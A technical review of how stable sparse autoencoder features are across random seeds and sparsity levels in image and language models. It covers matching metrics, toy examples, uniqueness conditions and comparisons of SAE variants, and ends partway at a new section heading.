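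A more serious problem is that very local atoms match too easily when shifts are allowed. Two atoms that each consist of one bright pixel in different places have a cosine of 0, but a similarity of 1 after the right shift. The closer an SAE-FNO's Hoyer scores are to 1, the less information its identity consistency adds to them, because almost any two atoms of that shape would match. Two waves with the same frequency but different phases also match perfectly once shifted. Scoring both designs with and without shifts, alongside a random baseline, would show how much of any difference between their scores comes from the measure rather than the SAE.

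### Dead, rare and surplus features

Dead atoms can raise or lower the mean cosine similarity between two dictionaries. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 atoms are dead in both SAEs, and that the live atoms match with a mean cosine of 0.8. If the dead atoms kept different random starting directions and match at about 0.1, the overall mean is 0.66. If both SAEs started from the same seed and the dead atoms never moved, each dead atom has an exact copy in the other dictionary, and the overall mean is 0.84. A change in the number of dead atoms between two sparsity levels could therefore look like a change in stability, even if the live features match equally well.

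Brzozowski and Chung describe a disagreement that different numbers of dead features may partly explain. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent.

Rare features also lower the average. In a TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained on a language model, matched features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.514 in the rarest group and 0.964 in the most frequent. They recommend reporting the score by frequency, which shows whether a low average comes from the whole dictionary or from features that rarely activate.

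A dictionary with more atoms than the data needs can also score low when compared between training runs, even if it has learned all the true features. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 atoms to learn 80 true features. The match with the true features was 0.95, but the match between two training runs was only 0.77. Their explanation is that several atoms can represent one true feature about equally well, and different runs learn different sets. The match with the true features also counts only the best 80 atoms, whereas the match between runs counts all 160.

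### A shared offset inflates cosines

The cosine measures angles from the origin, so it is misleading when all atoms lie off to one side. Suppose that every atom is the sum of the same vector m and a part of its own, and that the individual parts have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to m. The cosine between any two atoms is then

$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + 1}$$

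even though they have nothing in common except m. An offset of length 0.65 is enough for a cosine of 0.3.

Brzozowski and Chung grouped DINOv2 patch activations by K-means clustering and found that subtracting the mean activation lowered the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.298 to −0.001. In a small language model, the same step lowered it from 0.362 to 0.002. Their DINOv2 patches all came from photographs of rabbits, so the effect of subtracting the mean could be larger or smaller on more varied images.

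If all atoms carry an offset of that size, a threshold of 0.7 is easier to pass. The shared part contributes 0.298 to the cosine, so the individual parts need a cosine of only (0.7 − 0.298)/0.702 = 0.57. The effect depends on the type of SAE. The decoder bias of a standard SAE can represent the mean, so the atoms don't have to. The atoms of an archetypal SAE are weighted averages of data points, so they tend to keep the offset. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

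### Do the two features fire on the same images?

Two atoms can point the same way and still belong to features that respond to different inputs. To check this, researchers run the same images through both SAEs, record the codes of two features, and compare the two lists of values. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure this code similarity by the cosine between the two lists:

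$$\rho = \frac{\sum_x z(x)\, z'(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x z(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x z'(x)^2}}$$

where x runs over the inputs, z(x) is the code of the first SAE's feature on input x, and z′(x) is the code of the second SAE's feature on the same input. The result is 1 if the codes are proportional and 0 if the features are never active together.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that code similarity can be at its maximum when atom similarity is 0, and vice versa, even if both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. Suppose two halves of a logo always appear together at equal strength, and both SAEs have one atom for each half. The left-half atom of one SAE and the right-half atom of the other have identical codes but can be perpendicular. Now suppose both SAEs have two atoms with the same direction, one active on indoor scenes and the other on outdoor scenes. The indoor atom of one SAE and the outdoor atom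 of the other have a cosine of 1 but a code similarity of 0.

Comparing encoder directions takes less compute and still gives some evidence of a match, because a feature's encoder direction helps determine when it is active. Paulo and Belrose matched two SAEs once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions, and some features were paired differently. Li demonstrated the problem by copying an SAE and reassigning its encoder directions among the atoms. Every atom had an exact counterpart in the copy, but removing the two features in a pair never changed the model's output in the same way.

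Li also gives a formula that combines atoms and codes. It measures the squared difference between what two features add to the activations, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here c is the cosine of the atoms, ρ is the code similarity, and r is the overall size of the second feature's codes divided by that of the first. The error is 0 only if all three equal 1. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², reached when r = cρ. A pair with c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same patches. Li accepts an error of at most 0.25, which requires cρ to be at least 0.87, so no pair at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 would count as the same feature.

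Good agreement between atoms does not guarantee good agreement between codes. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured both kinds of agreement on synthetic data with known features. Their modified SAE recovered the true atoms about equally well on two kinds of data, with distances of 0.184 and about 0.19, but agreement on when features were active was 0.52 on the first kind and about 0.82 on the second.

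Two features in a vision model can appear to match when their activations are compared by image but not when they are compared by patch. For example, a feature for rabbit ears and one for rabbit eyes could look like the same feature in a comparison by image, because they are active on many of the same images. Comparing them by patch would tell them apart, since they are active on different patches.

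Code similarity is hard to compare across sparsity levels because it depends on how often features are active. If two unrelated features are each active on a share q of inputs, always at the same strength, their code similarity is q. With 1,000 atoms, the average of this chance level rises from 0.05 at k = 50 to 0.5 at k = 500. A feature's codes can also change while its atom stays the same. If a feature is active on 5% of inputs at k = 50 and on 20%, including the original 5%, at k = 200, the similarity between its two sets of codes is √(0.05/0.2) = 0.5. The drop is smaller if the added activations are weak, as they often should be, because a larger k admits lower-ranked values.

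One-to-one matching by codes also fails when a feature splits. Suppose one SAE has a single rabbit feature, and the other has two features with the same direction that carry two thirds and one third of its squared activation. Their code similarities to the rabbit feature are √(2/3) = 0.82 and √(1/3) = 0.58, but it can be matched with only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each feature a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation, and distribute that weight over the other dictionary so that similar features receive most of it. In this example, two thirds of the rabbit feature's weight goes to one counterpart and one third to the other. This weighting excludes dead features. It also gives rare features little weight, so a dictionary could lose many of them between two sparsity levels with almost no effect on the overall comparison.

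## Why would a different sparsity level produce different features?

If too few features are active per input, an SAE merges features that occur together, as in the earlier image-patch example at k = 1. If too many are active, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well, so the reconstruction error does not determine which one training finds.

### A toy case with two atoms

Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose half of the inputs are a and the other half are a + b. The separated dictionary {a, b} contains the two features that make up the data, while the merged dictionary {a, (a + b)/√2} has one atom for each kind of input.

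At k = 1, the merged dictionary reconstructs both inputs exactly, because each is a multiple of one atom. The separated dictionary can represent only one of the two parts of a + b, which leaves a squared error of 1. At k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly. The merged dictionary represents a + b as √2 times its second atom, with a coefficient of zero on the first. A standard encoder can produce the merged dictionary's codes with the directions a − b and √2b, since encoder directions need not equal the atoms.

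| | {a, b} | {a, (a + b)/√2} |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on a, k = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on a + b, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error on either input, k = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm of the exact code for a + b | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error on b alone, k = 2, non-negative codes | 0 | 0.5 |

Two SAEs trained at k = 1 and k = 2 could therefore learn different dictionaries even if both trained perfectly. One-to-one matching would pair a with a (cosine 1) and b with the merged atom (cosine 0.707), for a mean of 0.854. With a threshold of 0.7, both features would count as having survived.

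Comparing codes gives the opposite result for each pair. Atom b and the merged atom are active on the same inputs, with proportional activations, so their code similarity is 1. Atom a is the same in both dictionaries, but it is active on every input in the separated dictionary and on only half of them in the merged one, so the similarity between its two codes is 0.707.

An L1 penalty also favours the merged atom. An exact code for a + b has an L1 norm of 2 in the separated dictionary and 1.41 in the merged one. When atoms have length one, the L1 norm of an exact code can't be smaller than the length of the input. The merged dictionary reaches that minimum on both inputs, so it has the lowest possible loss for any penalty weight λ.

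Inputs that contain b alone break the tie at k = 2, because the merged dictionary could reconstruct b only by subtracting a, which non-negative codes rule out. Its lowest possible error on b is 0.5. At k = 1, merging still gives the lower error overall unless b alone is at least twice as common as a + b.

Even at k = 2, atoms in the directions a − b/2 and b − a/2 can reconstruct a, b and a + b exactly with non-negative codes, just as the separated dictionary {a, b} can. But they need two active features for every input, while the separated dictionary needs two only for a + b. If the three inputs are equally common and the SAE may use an average of 4/3 features per input, this is the correct sparsity level, and the correct features, a and b, form the only dictionary with zero error. This is because at least two of the inputs must use a single atom each, so the atoms must point along two of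 the inputs, and only a and b can also be combined with non-negative codes to build the third.

### Merging, absorption and splitting

In the original version of the toy case, where b never occurs without a, no sparsity level favours the separated dictionary. This happens whenever one feature implies another. For example, a could stand for "animal" and b for whatever distinguishes birds from other animals. In the merged dictionary, the bird atom already contains the animal direction, so the animal feature stays inactive on birds. Researchers call this absorption, and it is easy to overlook because the images that activate the animal feature most strongly would still all show animals.

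Feature splitting replaces a general feature with several narrower ones, such as "car wheels" and "bicycle wheels" in place of "wheels". It usually appears when the dictionary grows, but training for a low L0 also encourages it. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) illustrates this with two binary features, A and B. An SAE can learn one atom for each, or three atoms for "only A", "only B" and "both". Both versions reconstruct equally well, but the second never has more than one active atom, so its average L0 is lower if A and B ever occur together.

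If A and B each have an atom, the usefulness of a third atom that replaces them when both are present depends on how often A and B occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the number of bits needed to transmit which features are active. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, adding the third atom lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the number of bits per input from 0.94 to 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, adding it lowers L0 to 0.12 and the number of bits to 0.69. Minimizing L0 favors the third atom in both cases, while minimizing the number of bits favors it only when A and B often occur together.

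### Evidence that a wrong L0 gives wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested merging on synthetic data with known features and a known true L0, the average number of features present in an input. In their smallest experiment, five features in 20 dimensions were each present in 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One of them tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five exactly. At L0 = 1.8, the atoms for the other four features each gained a component of the first, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the first feature tended to occur without the others, their atoms gained a negative component of it, and when the features were uncorrelated, the atoms did not mix them.

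They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when k is too small. The proof assumes perpendicular features and a TopK SAE without biases, whose encoder directions equal its atoms. Suppose that feature i is in the code, while feature j is present in the input but left out. Tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount ε changes the expected error by approximately

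$$-2\,\varepsilon\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where P is the probability of this situation and the average is over the sizes mᵢ and mⱼ of the two features when it occurs. Both sizes are positive, so a small tilt always helps.

Taken literally, the formula predicts positive mixing between any two features that ever meet this condition, so it does not explain why the experiment found negative mixing for some features and none for others. A likely reason is that the trained SAEs have a decoder bias. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so tilting an atom helps only to the extent that the two features vary together.

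A larger experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was set to 5, every atom mixed features. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many atoms were still correct. With L0 set to 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. When L0 is set too low, lower reconstruction error is therefore not evidence of better features.

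This asymmetry matters when the anchor model has a small k, such as the k = 50 used by Tolooshams and colleagues. If 50 is too low for the data, the anchor's features are mixtures. A model with a larger k may separate these mixtures, which would lower the identity score even though the features had improved.

Two SAEs with the same final L0 can also learn different features if one reached it from above and the other from below. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to the correct 11 during training, many atoms stayed wrong. When they lowered it from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. Makhzani and Frey (2013) had already recommended starting high in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, where they lowered k from 100 to 15 during training because a low k from the start left many atoms unused.

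Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect measures. The first was the mean absolute cosine similarity between the atoms of a single dictionary. In the synthetic experiments, this was lowest at the true L0, because atoms that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. The second was sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise labelled properties of a text from only a few of the SAE's features.

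They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the layers they examined first, the cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that value. Most of the public language SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. On one Gemma layer, however, the cosine stayed almost flat over a wide range above 200, so they recommend using the cosine to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum.

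A single optimum may not suit every feature. At L0 = 750 on Gemma, some atoms seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, which suggests L0 was too high for some features and too low for others. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. In a synthetic test with 25 atoms for 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, and some mixing remained even at that value.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test image models. The evidence from images is less direct, because it comes from SAEs trained on the pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits, and the researchers judged the atoms by eye. Makhzani and Frey found very local features at k = 100, longer strokes at k = 40 and overly global features at k = 10. Ayonrinde and colleagues found small fragments at high L0, strokes at intermediate values and near-complete digits at low L0. This is what we would expect from merging, since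 strokes of the same digit occur together. Tolooshams and colleagues also report changes in structure for SAE-MLP and for SAE-CNN, which uses ordinary convolutions.

Neither MNIST study isolates the effect on feature identity. Makhzani and Frey did not match atoms between sparsity levels, and Ayonrinde and colleagues changed the dictionary size together with L0 to keep the reconstruction error constant. It is also unclear which features are correct for a handwritten digit. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the strokes because they give the shortest description, which takes at most about

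$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 p)$$

bits per input. Here B is the number of bits for each active value, and log₂ p is the number needed to specify which of the p atoms it belongs to. Fragments need too many active values, and whole digits need too many atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this criterion can't choose L0 for a fixed dictionary size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error.

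### The correct L0 is not always enough

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that TopK SAEs can fail to recover the true features even when k equals the average number of active features. Its synthetic inputs had 768 dimensions and combined an average of 60 random atoms, all equally likely to occur. The SAEs used k = 60 and had as many atoms as the true dictionary. When learned and true atoms were matched one to one, their mean cosine similarity was 0.98 for 3,072 atoms, 0.81 for 6,144, 0.23 for 9,216 and 0.18 for 12,288. The last value is close to chance, since the best match among 12,288 random atoms would have a cosine similarity of up to about 0.16.

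A method that searches for a good code for each input during training recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly from the same inputs, so the data did not prevent recovery. Searching for better codes only after training did little when the TopK SAE had already learned the wrong atoms. So two dictionaries can differ because training failed at one or both sparsity levels, even if k suits the data.

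### When is a sparse code unique?

A classical result from sparse coding, usually credited to Donoho and Elad (2003), gives a condition under which an input has only one code with at most k active atoms:

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Here μ is the largest cosine between two different atoms, ignoring its sign. Suppose m unit-length atoms with non-zero weights sum to zero, and let c be the weight with the largest absolute value. In the dot product of this sum with the atom weighted by c, the other m − 1 terms must cancel c. Each has absolute value at most μ|c|, so (m − 1)μ ≥ 1 and therefore m ≥ 1 + 1/μ. If an input had two different codes with at most k active atoms each, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that sums to zero. This is impossible if 2k < 1 + 1/μ.

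Makhzani and Frey give the condition without the factor ½, as k ≤ 1 + 1/μ, which allows values of k that are too large. With the atoms a, b and (a + b)/√2, μ is 0.707, so their version allows k = 2, while the correct version allows only k = 1. The input 2a + b has at least two codes that use two atoms, either 2 on a and 1 on b, or 1 on a and √2 on (a + b)/√2.

Fel and colleagues report μ for DINOv2 under the name coherence, defined as the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. For SAEs with 2,000 atoms, they found 0.560 with JumpReLU, 0.728 with TopK and 0.838 with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Even the lowest of these puts the limit at ½(1 + 1/0.56) = 1.39, so the condition covers only k = 1. Covering k = 2 would require μ below 1/3, and k = 32 would require it below 1/63. With 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.028, so no dictionary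 of that size could satisfy the condition beyond k = 18.

The condition is sufficient for codes to be unique, but not necessary. In the toy case, the merged dictionary has μ = 0.707 and fails the condition at k = 2, yet every input has exactly one code because the dictionary's two atoms are linearly independent. The condition is strict because μ depends only on the most similar pair of atoms, so one pair of near-duplicates raises it to almost 1 even if the other atoms are nearly perpendicular. The condition also does not account for SAE codes being non-negative, which rules out some alternative codes.

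In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, the largest cosine similarity among 3,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions is about 0.19, so the condition holds only up to k = 3. Their TopK SAE still recovered the atoms almost perfectly at k = 60, and optimising the codes separately for each input raised their mean correlation with the true codes to 0.95.

Satisfying the condition would not guarantee stable features either. The condition applies only to the codes for a fixed dictionary, whereas an SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. In the toy case at k = 2, the separated and merged dictionaries both fit the data, even though each gives every input exactly one code.

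## How much do the features of standard sparse autoencoders change?

Two standard SAEs trained on the same image model usually learn features that only partly match. The stability score, which is the mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, is 0.54 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and between 0.70 and 0.76 for TopK SAEs on a convolutional network. These scores are not directly comparable, because the DINOv2 score is for SAEs with different random seeds and the other scores are for SAEs with different sparsity levels.

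### Changing the sparsity level

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) directly tested how stable features are across sparsity levels in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 8, 16 and 32 and compared the dictionaries in pairs, keeping the layer and the number of atoms the same. The stability score was 0.76 after the second of the network's four blocks and 0.70 after the fourth.

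The test is a side result. The main subject of *FaCT* is a classifier whose predictions divide exactly into contributions from SAE features. The SAE sits inside the network, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction. The contributions add up only if there are no bias terms, so the researchers removed them from the SAE and used a B-cos version of DenseNet-121. Each unit in a B-cos network computes

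$$f(x) = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\lvert \cos(\hat{w}, x) \rvert^{B-1}$$

where ŵ is a weight vector of length one. With B above 1, the output is large only if x points in nearly the same direction as ŵ.

Removing the biases affects the features, because the SAE then needs ordinary atoms to represent the mean activation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that some runs had features active on more than 60% of patches. At early layers, a few features were active on every sample, and the researchers suspect that these represent the mean. If three features are always active, k = 8 leaves five for whatever distinguishes one patch from another and k = 32 leaves 29, so the two levels differ by a factor of almost six instead of four. A few atoms that represent the mean hardly affect the average cosine over thousands of atoms, but if many atoms contain part of the mean, all the cosines rise.

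The paper gives one score per layer, so it is unclear whether the features at k = 8 are less similar to those at k = 32 than to those at k = 16. An average of 0.70 could also mean either that every atom turned by 46 degrees or that most atoms stayed the same while the rest were replaced.

In the second case, the replaced atoms still contribute their chance similarity. The activations of a standard DenseNet-121 have 256 dimensions per position after block 2 and 1,024 after block 4, so the formula for random atoms gives chance similarities of about 0.27 and 0.14. Scores of 0.76 and 0.70 would mean that 67% and 65% of the atoms survived unchanged. Most of the apparent difference between the two layers could therefore come from the number of dimensions.

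Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also trained SAEs on a vision transformer at the same three values of k, but they report cross-sparsity scores only for DenseNet-121.

### Changing the random seed

The cross-seed measurements come from Fel and colleagues, who tested SAEs and older methods on four image models at five sparsity levels each, with four runs that differed only in seed. Their most detailed results are for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and codes that are 90% sparse. The table includes two variants of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) that accept activations with negative entries.

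| Method | Stability | R² | Share of dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.00 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.00 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.00 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.064 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.031 |

The SAEs reconstruct the activations much better than the NMF variants but are less stable. Fel and colleagues report the same trade-off across the models and sparsity levels they tested, and a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data. Each of these scores compares runs at a single sparsity level, so the five levels give five cross-seed baselines but no measure of how stable features are from one sparsity level to another.

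As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that half of the features reappear under a new seed and the other half are replaced by features perpendicular to the old ones. With 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, chance similarity is about 0.14, so under this interpretation 47% of features would reappear for TopK and 66% for L1.

Their own example does not fit the interpretation well. The second most important feature for the class "rabbit" in one run had a match with a cosine similarity of only 0.58 in another, which is far from identical but also far above chance. An average can't show how common such intermediate cases are. For a language model, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports the full distribution, which has one peak of close matches and one of poor matches. Image models may have the same split, but the DINOv2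 averages do not establish it.

Fel and colleagues trace the effect of the seed to the way training updates the atoms. Let A contain one activation per row, Z the corresponding codes, and D one atom per row. Each step of gradient descent on the reconstruction error changes the dictionary in proportion to

$$Z^{\top}A - Z^{\top}Z\,D$$

The first term pulls each atom towards the activations on which it is active. The second term subtracts what the active atoms already reconstruct, so it depends on the atoms' current directions and therefore on their initial ones. Fel and colleagues suggest that this term can move atoms away from the data and make the result depend on the seed.

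The second term alone can't explain why finished dictionaries differ. When training settles, the two terms balance. If Z⊤Z has an inverse, and leaving aside the fixed length of the atoms, this gives

$$D = (Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}Z^{\top}A$$

so a given set of codes allows only one dictionary, whatever the seed. Two finished runs can differ only if their codes differ, which means that different combinations of atoms came to represent the same patches. TopK makes this likely, because an atom outside the k largest gets no correction from that patch, so small differences at the start can decide which atom learns what.

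### A cross-sparsity score needs a cross-seed baseline

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues consider their scores of 0.76 and 0.70 "quite on par" with the value of about 0.5 that Fel and colleagues found for TopK. The first test changes k and the second changes the seed, but they also differ in almost everything else, so the higher scores don't show that changing k alters the features less than changing the seed does.

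| | Cross-sparsity test | Cross-seed test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | B-cos DenseNet-121 | DINOv2 |
| Atoms | 8,192 or 16,384 | 2,000 |
| Atoms active per patch | 8, 16 or 32 | about 200 |
| Share of atoms active per patch | 0.05% to 0.4% | about 10% |
| Training patches | sampled by their effect on the prediction | all |
| Encoder bias | no | yes |
| TopK stability | 0.76 and 0.70 | 0.542 |

The stability test in *FaCT* also includes no runs that differ only in seed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from changing k. The cross-sparsity score after block 4 is 0.70. If two runs with the same k but different seeds scored 0.72 there, changing k would have almost no effect of its own, but if they scored 0.95, it would account for most of the disagreement.

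The description of the test also omits whether the SAEs started from the same seed, which can matter a great deal. For example, Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between SAEs from a public collection, trained on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 language models, and found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, and they think the positive result probably depended on it.

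Training SAEs with two seeds at each of the three sparsity levels would separate these effects. The six SAEs form 15 pairs, of which three differ only in seed, six only in k, and six in both. If the pairs that differ in both agree less than the pairs that differ only in seed, the sparsity level has an effect. If the pairs that differ only in k agree more than the pairs that differ in both, the shared seed has raised their scores. This would require only three more SAEs per layer than the existing test.

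A baseline at one sparsity level may not be enough, because cross-seed agreement can depend on k. Paulo and Belrose found that a higher k lowered the agreement between TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Song and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 640 at a different point in the same model and got the highest agreement at 20. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, they found that agreement was highest at 80. These results don't cover image models.

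Song and colleagues recommend using cross-seed agreement to choose k. They tested the effect of a wrong k on synthetic data with 40 known features, eight of which were present in each input. TopK SAEs recovered the true features best at k = 8, and recovery fell faster below this value than above it, much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. But Song and colleagues also warn that too small a k can produce features that are consistent yet incomplete, so high agreement at k = 8 would not prove that 8 is the right sparsity level.

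### Is TopK or L1 more stable?

On DINOv2, the L1 SAE was clearly more stable than the TopK SAE. Research on language models disagrees about which is more stable.

Paulo and Belrose match the features of two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by atom. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same counterpart both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this definition, two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between two seeds. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did. The difference between ReLU and TopK remained when the researchers controlled for sparsity.

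Song and colleagues reached the opposite ranking. They trained each type of SAE at several sparsity settings with three seeds per setting, then kept the setting with the highest mean cosine between matched atoms:

| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

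These results do not directly contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, because Song and colleagues compared each type of autoencoder at its own best setting, not at equal sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the best setting for ReLU was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. The two groups also used different scores, dictionary sizes and amounts of training data. JumpReLU ranked near the bottom on one model and second on the other, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

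Dead features are one proposed explanation for the gap. Song and colleagues observed that their ReLU SAE had many more features that were rarely or never active than their TopK SAE, and that these features lowered the ReLU SAE's average. If the active ReLU features had matched as well as the TopK features (0.818) and the dead ones only at chance (about 0.16), dead features would have to make up about 52% of the ReLU SAE's dictionary to explain its whole drop to 0.474. Rare features that match somewhat better than chance would have to be even more numerous.

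This explanation fails for DINOv2. The share of dead atoms was 0.00 for all three types of SAE that Fel and colleagues tested, but the L1 SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE. The fixed number of active features does not explain TopK's lower score either, because JumpReLU lets this number vary and was no more stable.

The L1 penalty itself may explain why the L1 SAE was more stable. Fel and colleagues found that the average cosine between an atom and its nearest real activation was 0.549 for L1, against 0.449 for TopK and JumpReLU. In the earlier toy case, the L1 penalty favoured the merged dictionary, whose atoms point in the same directions as whole inputs. The same effect could make atoms on DINOv2 both more stable and less well separated, but nobody has shown that it does. The three SAEs were compared at equal sparsity, not at equal reconstruction quality, and the L1 SAE had the lowest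 R².

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for TopK. Unlike the condition of Donoho and Elad, which covers only the codes, the theorem they adapt gives conditions under which the data determine the dictionary itself, up to the order and scaling of its atoms. Every input must have an exact code with at most k active atoms, such codes must be unique, and the data must include a suitable set of

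$$n = k \binom{p}{k}^2$$

different codes, where p is the number of atoms. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions, because it enforces the limit of k and minimises the reconstruction error.

No real SAE comes close to satisfying the theorem's conditions. For the smallest setting in *FaCT*, with 8,192 atoms and k = 8, the formula requires about 2 × 10⁵⁴ codes. The reconstruction is also inexact, with an R² of 89.5% on DINOv2. The conditions are only sufficient, so features could still be stable when they aren't met, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

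In a small synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions and k = 3, a TopK SAE matched the true features with a mean cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Random atoms in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU SAE had learned very little. Its result may reflect poor training settings more than a general weakness of the L1 penalty. The formula would require 940,800 codes here, and the test used only 50,000 inputs, so TopK can match the true features well even when the guarantee does not apply.

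### Stable accuracy does not require stable features

Task performance is easier to measure than feature identity, but it can stay steady while the features change. Olson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on DINOv2 codes had steady accuracy across most sparsity levels, so the codes kept the information needed to recognise the classes. This doesn't show that the same features carried that information, because each classifier learned its own weights for the dictionary it was given.

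In the toy case with inputs a and a + b, for example, a classifier can detect b by reading the second entry of the code in either dictionary. This entry is 0 for a and 1 for a + b with the separated dictionary, and 0 and √2 with the merged one. Both classifiers are always right, although the two atoms they rely on have a cosine similarity of only 0.707.

In *FaCT*, replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points in the models that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues selected. Such a small loss on real images also doesn't show that the features are stable, because the later layers receive only the sum of the active atoms. Two dictionaries that produce similar sums lead to similar predictions even if they divide the activation differently.

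In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared language-model SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, reconstructions from the SAEs trained on less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. But only 2% of features passed a strict one-to-one match with the reference at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million.

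Even a test that uses individual features did not detect this difference. Ghosh and colleagues measured how accurately the single best feature in each SAE recognised a labelled concept, and the results stayed close to the reference, sometimes above it. The test picks the best feature separately for each SAE, so accuracy can stay high even if a different feature is picked each time.

The experiment varied the amount of data but kept the sparsity setting, k, fixed, so it does not show how many features would change with k. There is also no clear maximum to compare the 29% with, since two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations with different seeds might share far fewer than 100% of their features.

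## Can a change in training make the features more stable?

Some changes in training make SAEs for image models agree more closely between random seeds. The best-supported change is to search for a good code for each patch instead of computing it in a single pass. The archetypal SAE had a larger reported gain, but its runs all started from the same dictionary, which can produce high agreement on its own. Most of these experiments compare seeds at a single sparsity level (k), so they don't show whether the same methods help when k changes.

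### Building atoms from the data

The atoms of a standard SAE can point anywhere. Fel and colleagues argue that this freedom makes the result sensitive to small differences in the data or the starting weights. In their archetypal SAE, each atom has to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over all 250 million DINOv2 activations would take far too many weights, so they first use K-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

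$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of C is a cluster centre, and each row of D is an atom. Each row of W holds one atom's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, the centres (4, 0) and (0, 2) with weights 0.75 and 0.25 give the atom (3, 0.5). Λ adds a small correction to each atom, and δ limits its length. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

The correction is needed because a cluster centre is an average, so it lies inside the cloud of activations. Averages of centres can't reach the cloud's outer edge, and non-negative codes can't always make up for this. With the correction, the archetypal SAE reconstructed DINOv2 activations almost as well as a TopK SAE that also had 2,000 atoms (R² of 89.34% against 89.52%). Its stability score over four runs was 0.927, against 0.542 for TopK. It was as stable as the two variants of matrix factorisation in the previous section,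 without their loss of reconstruction quality.

### Did the runs start out different?

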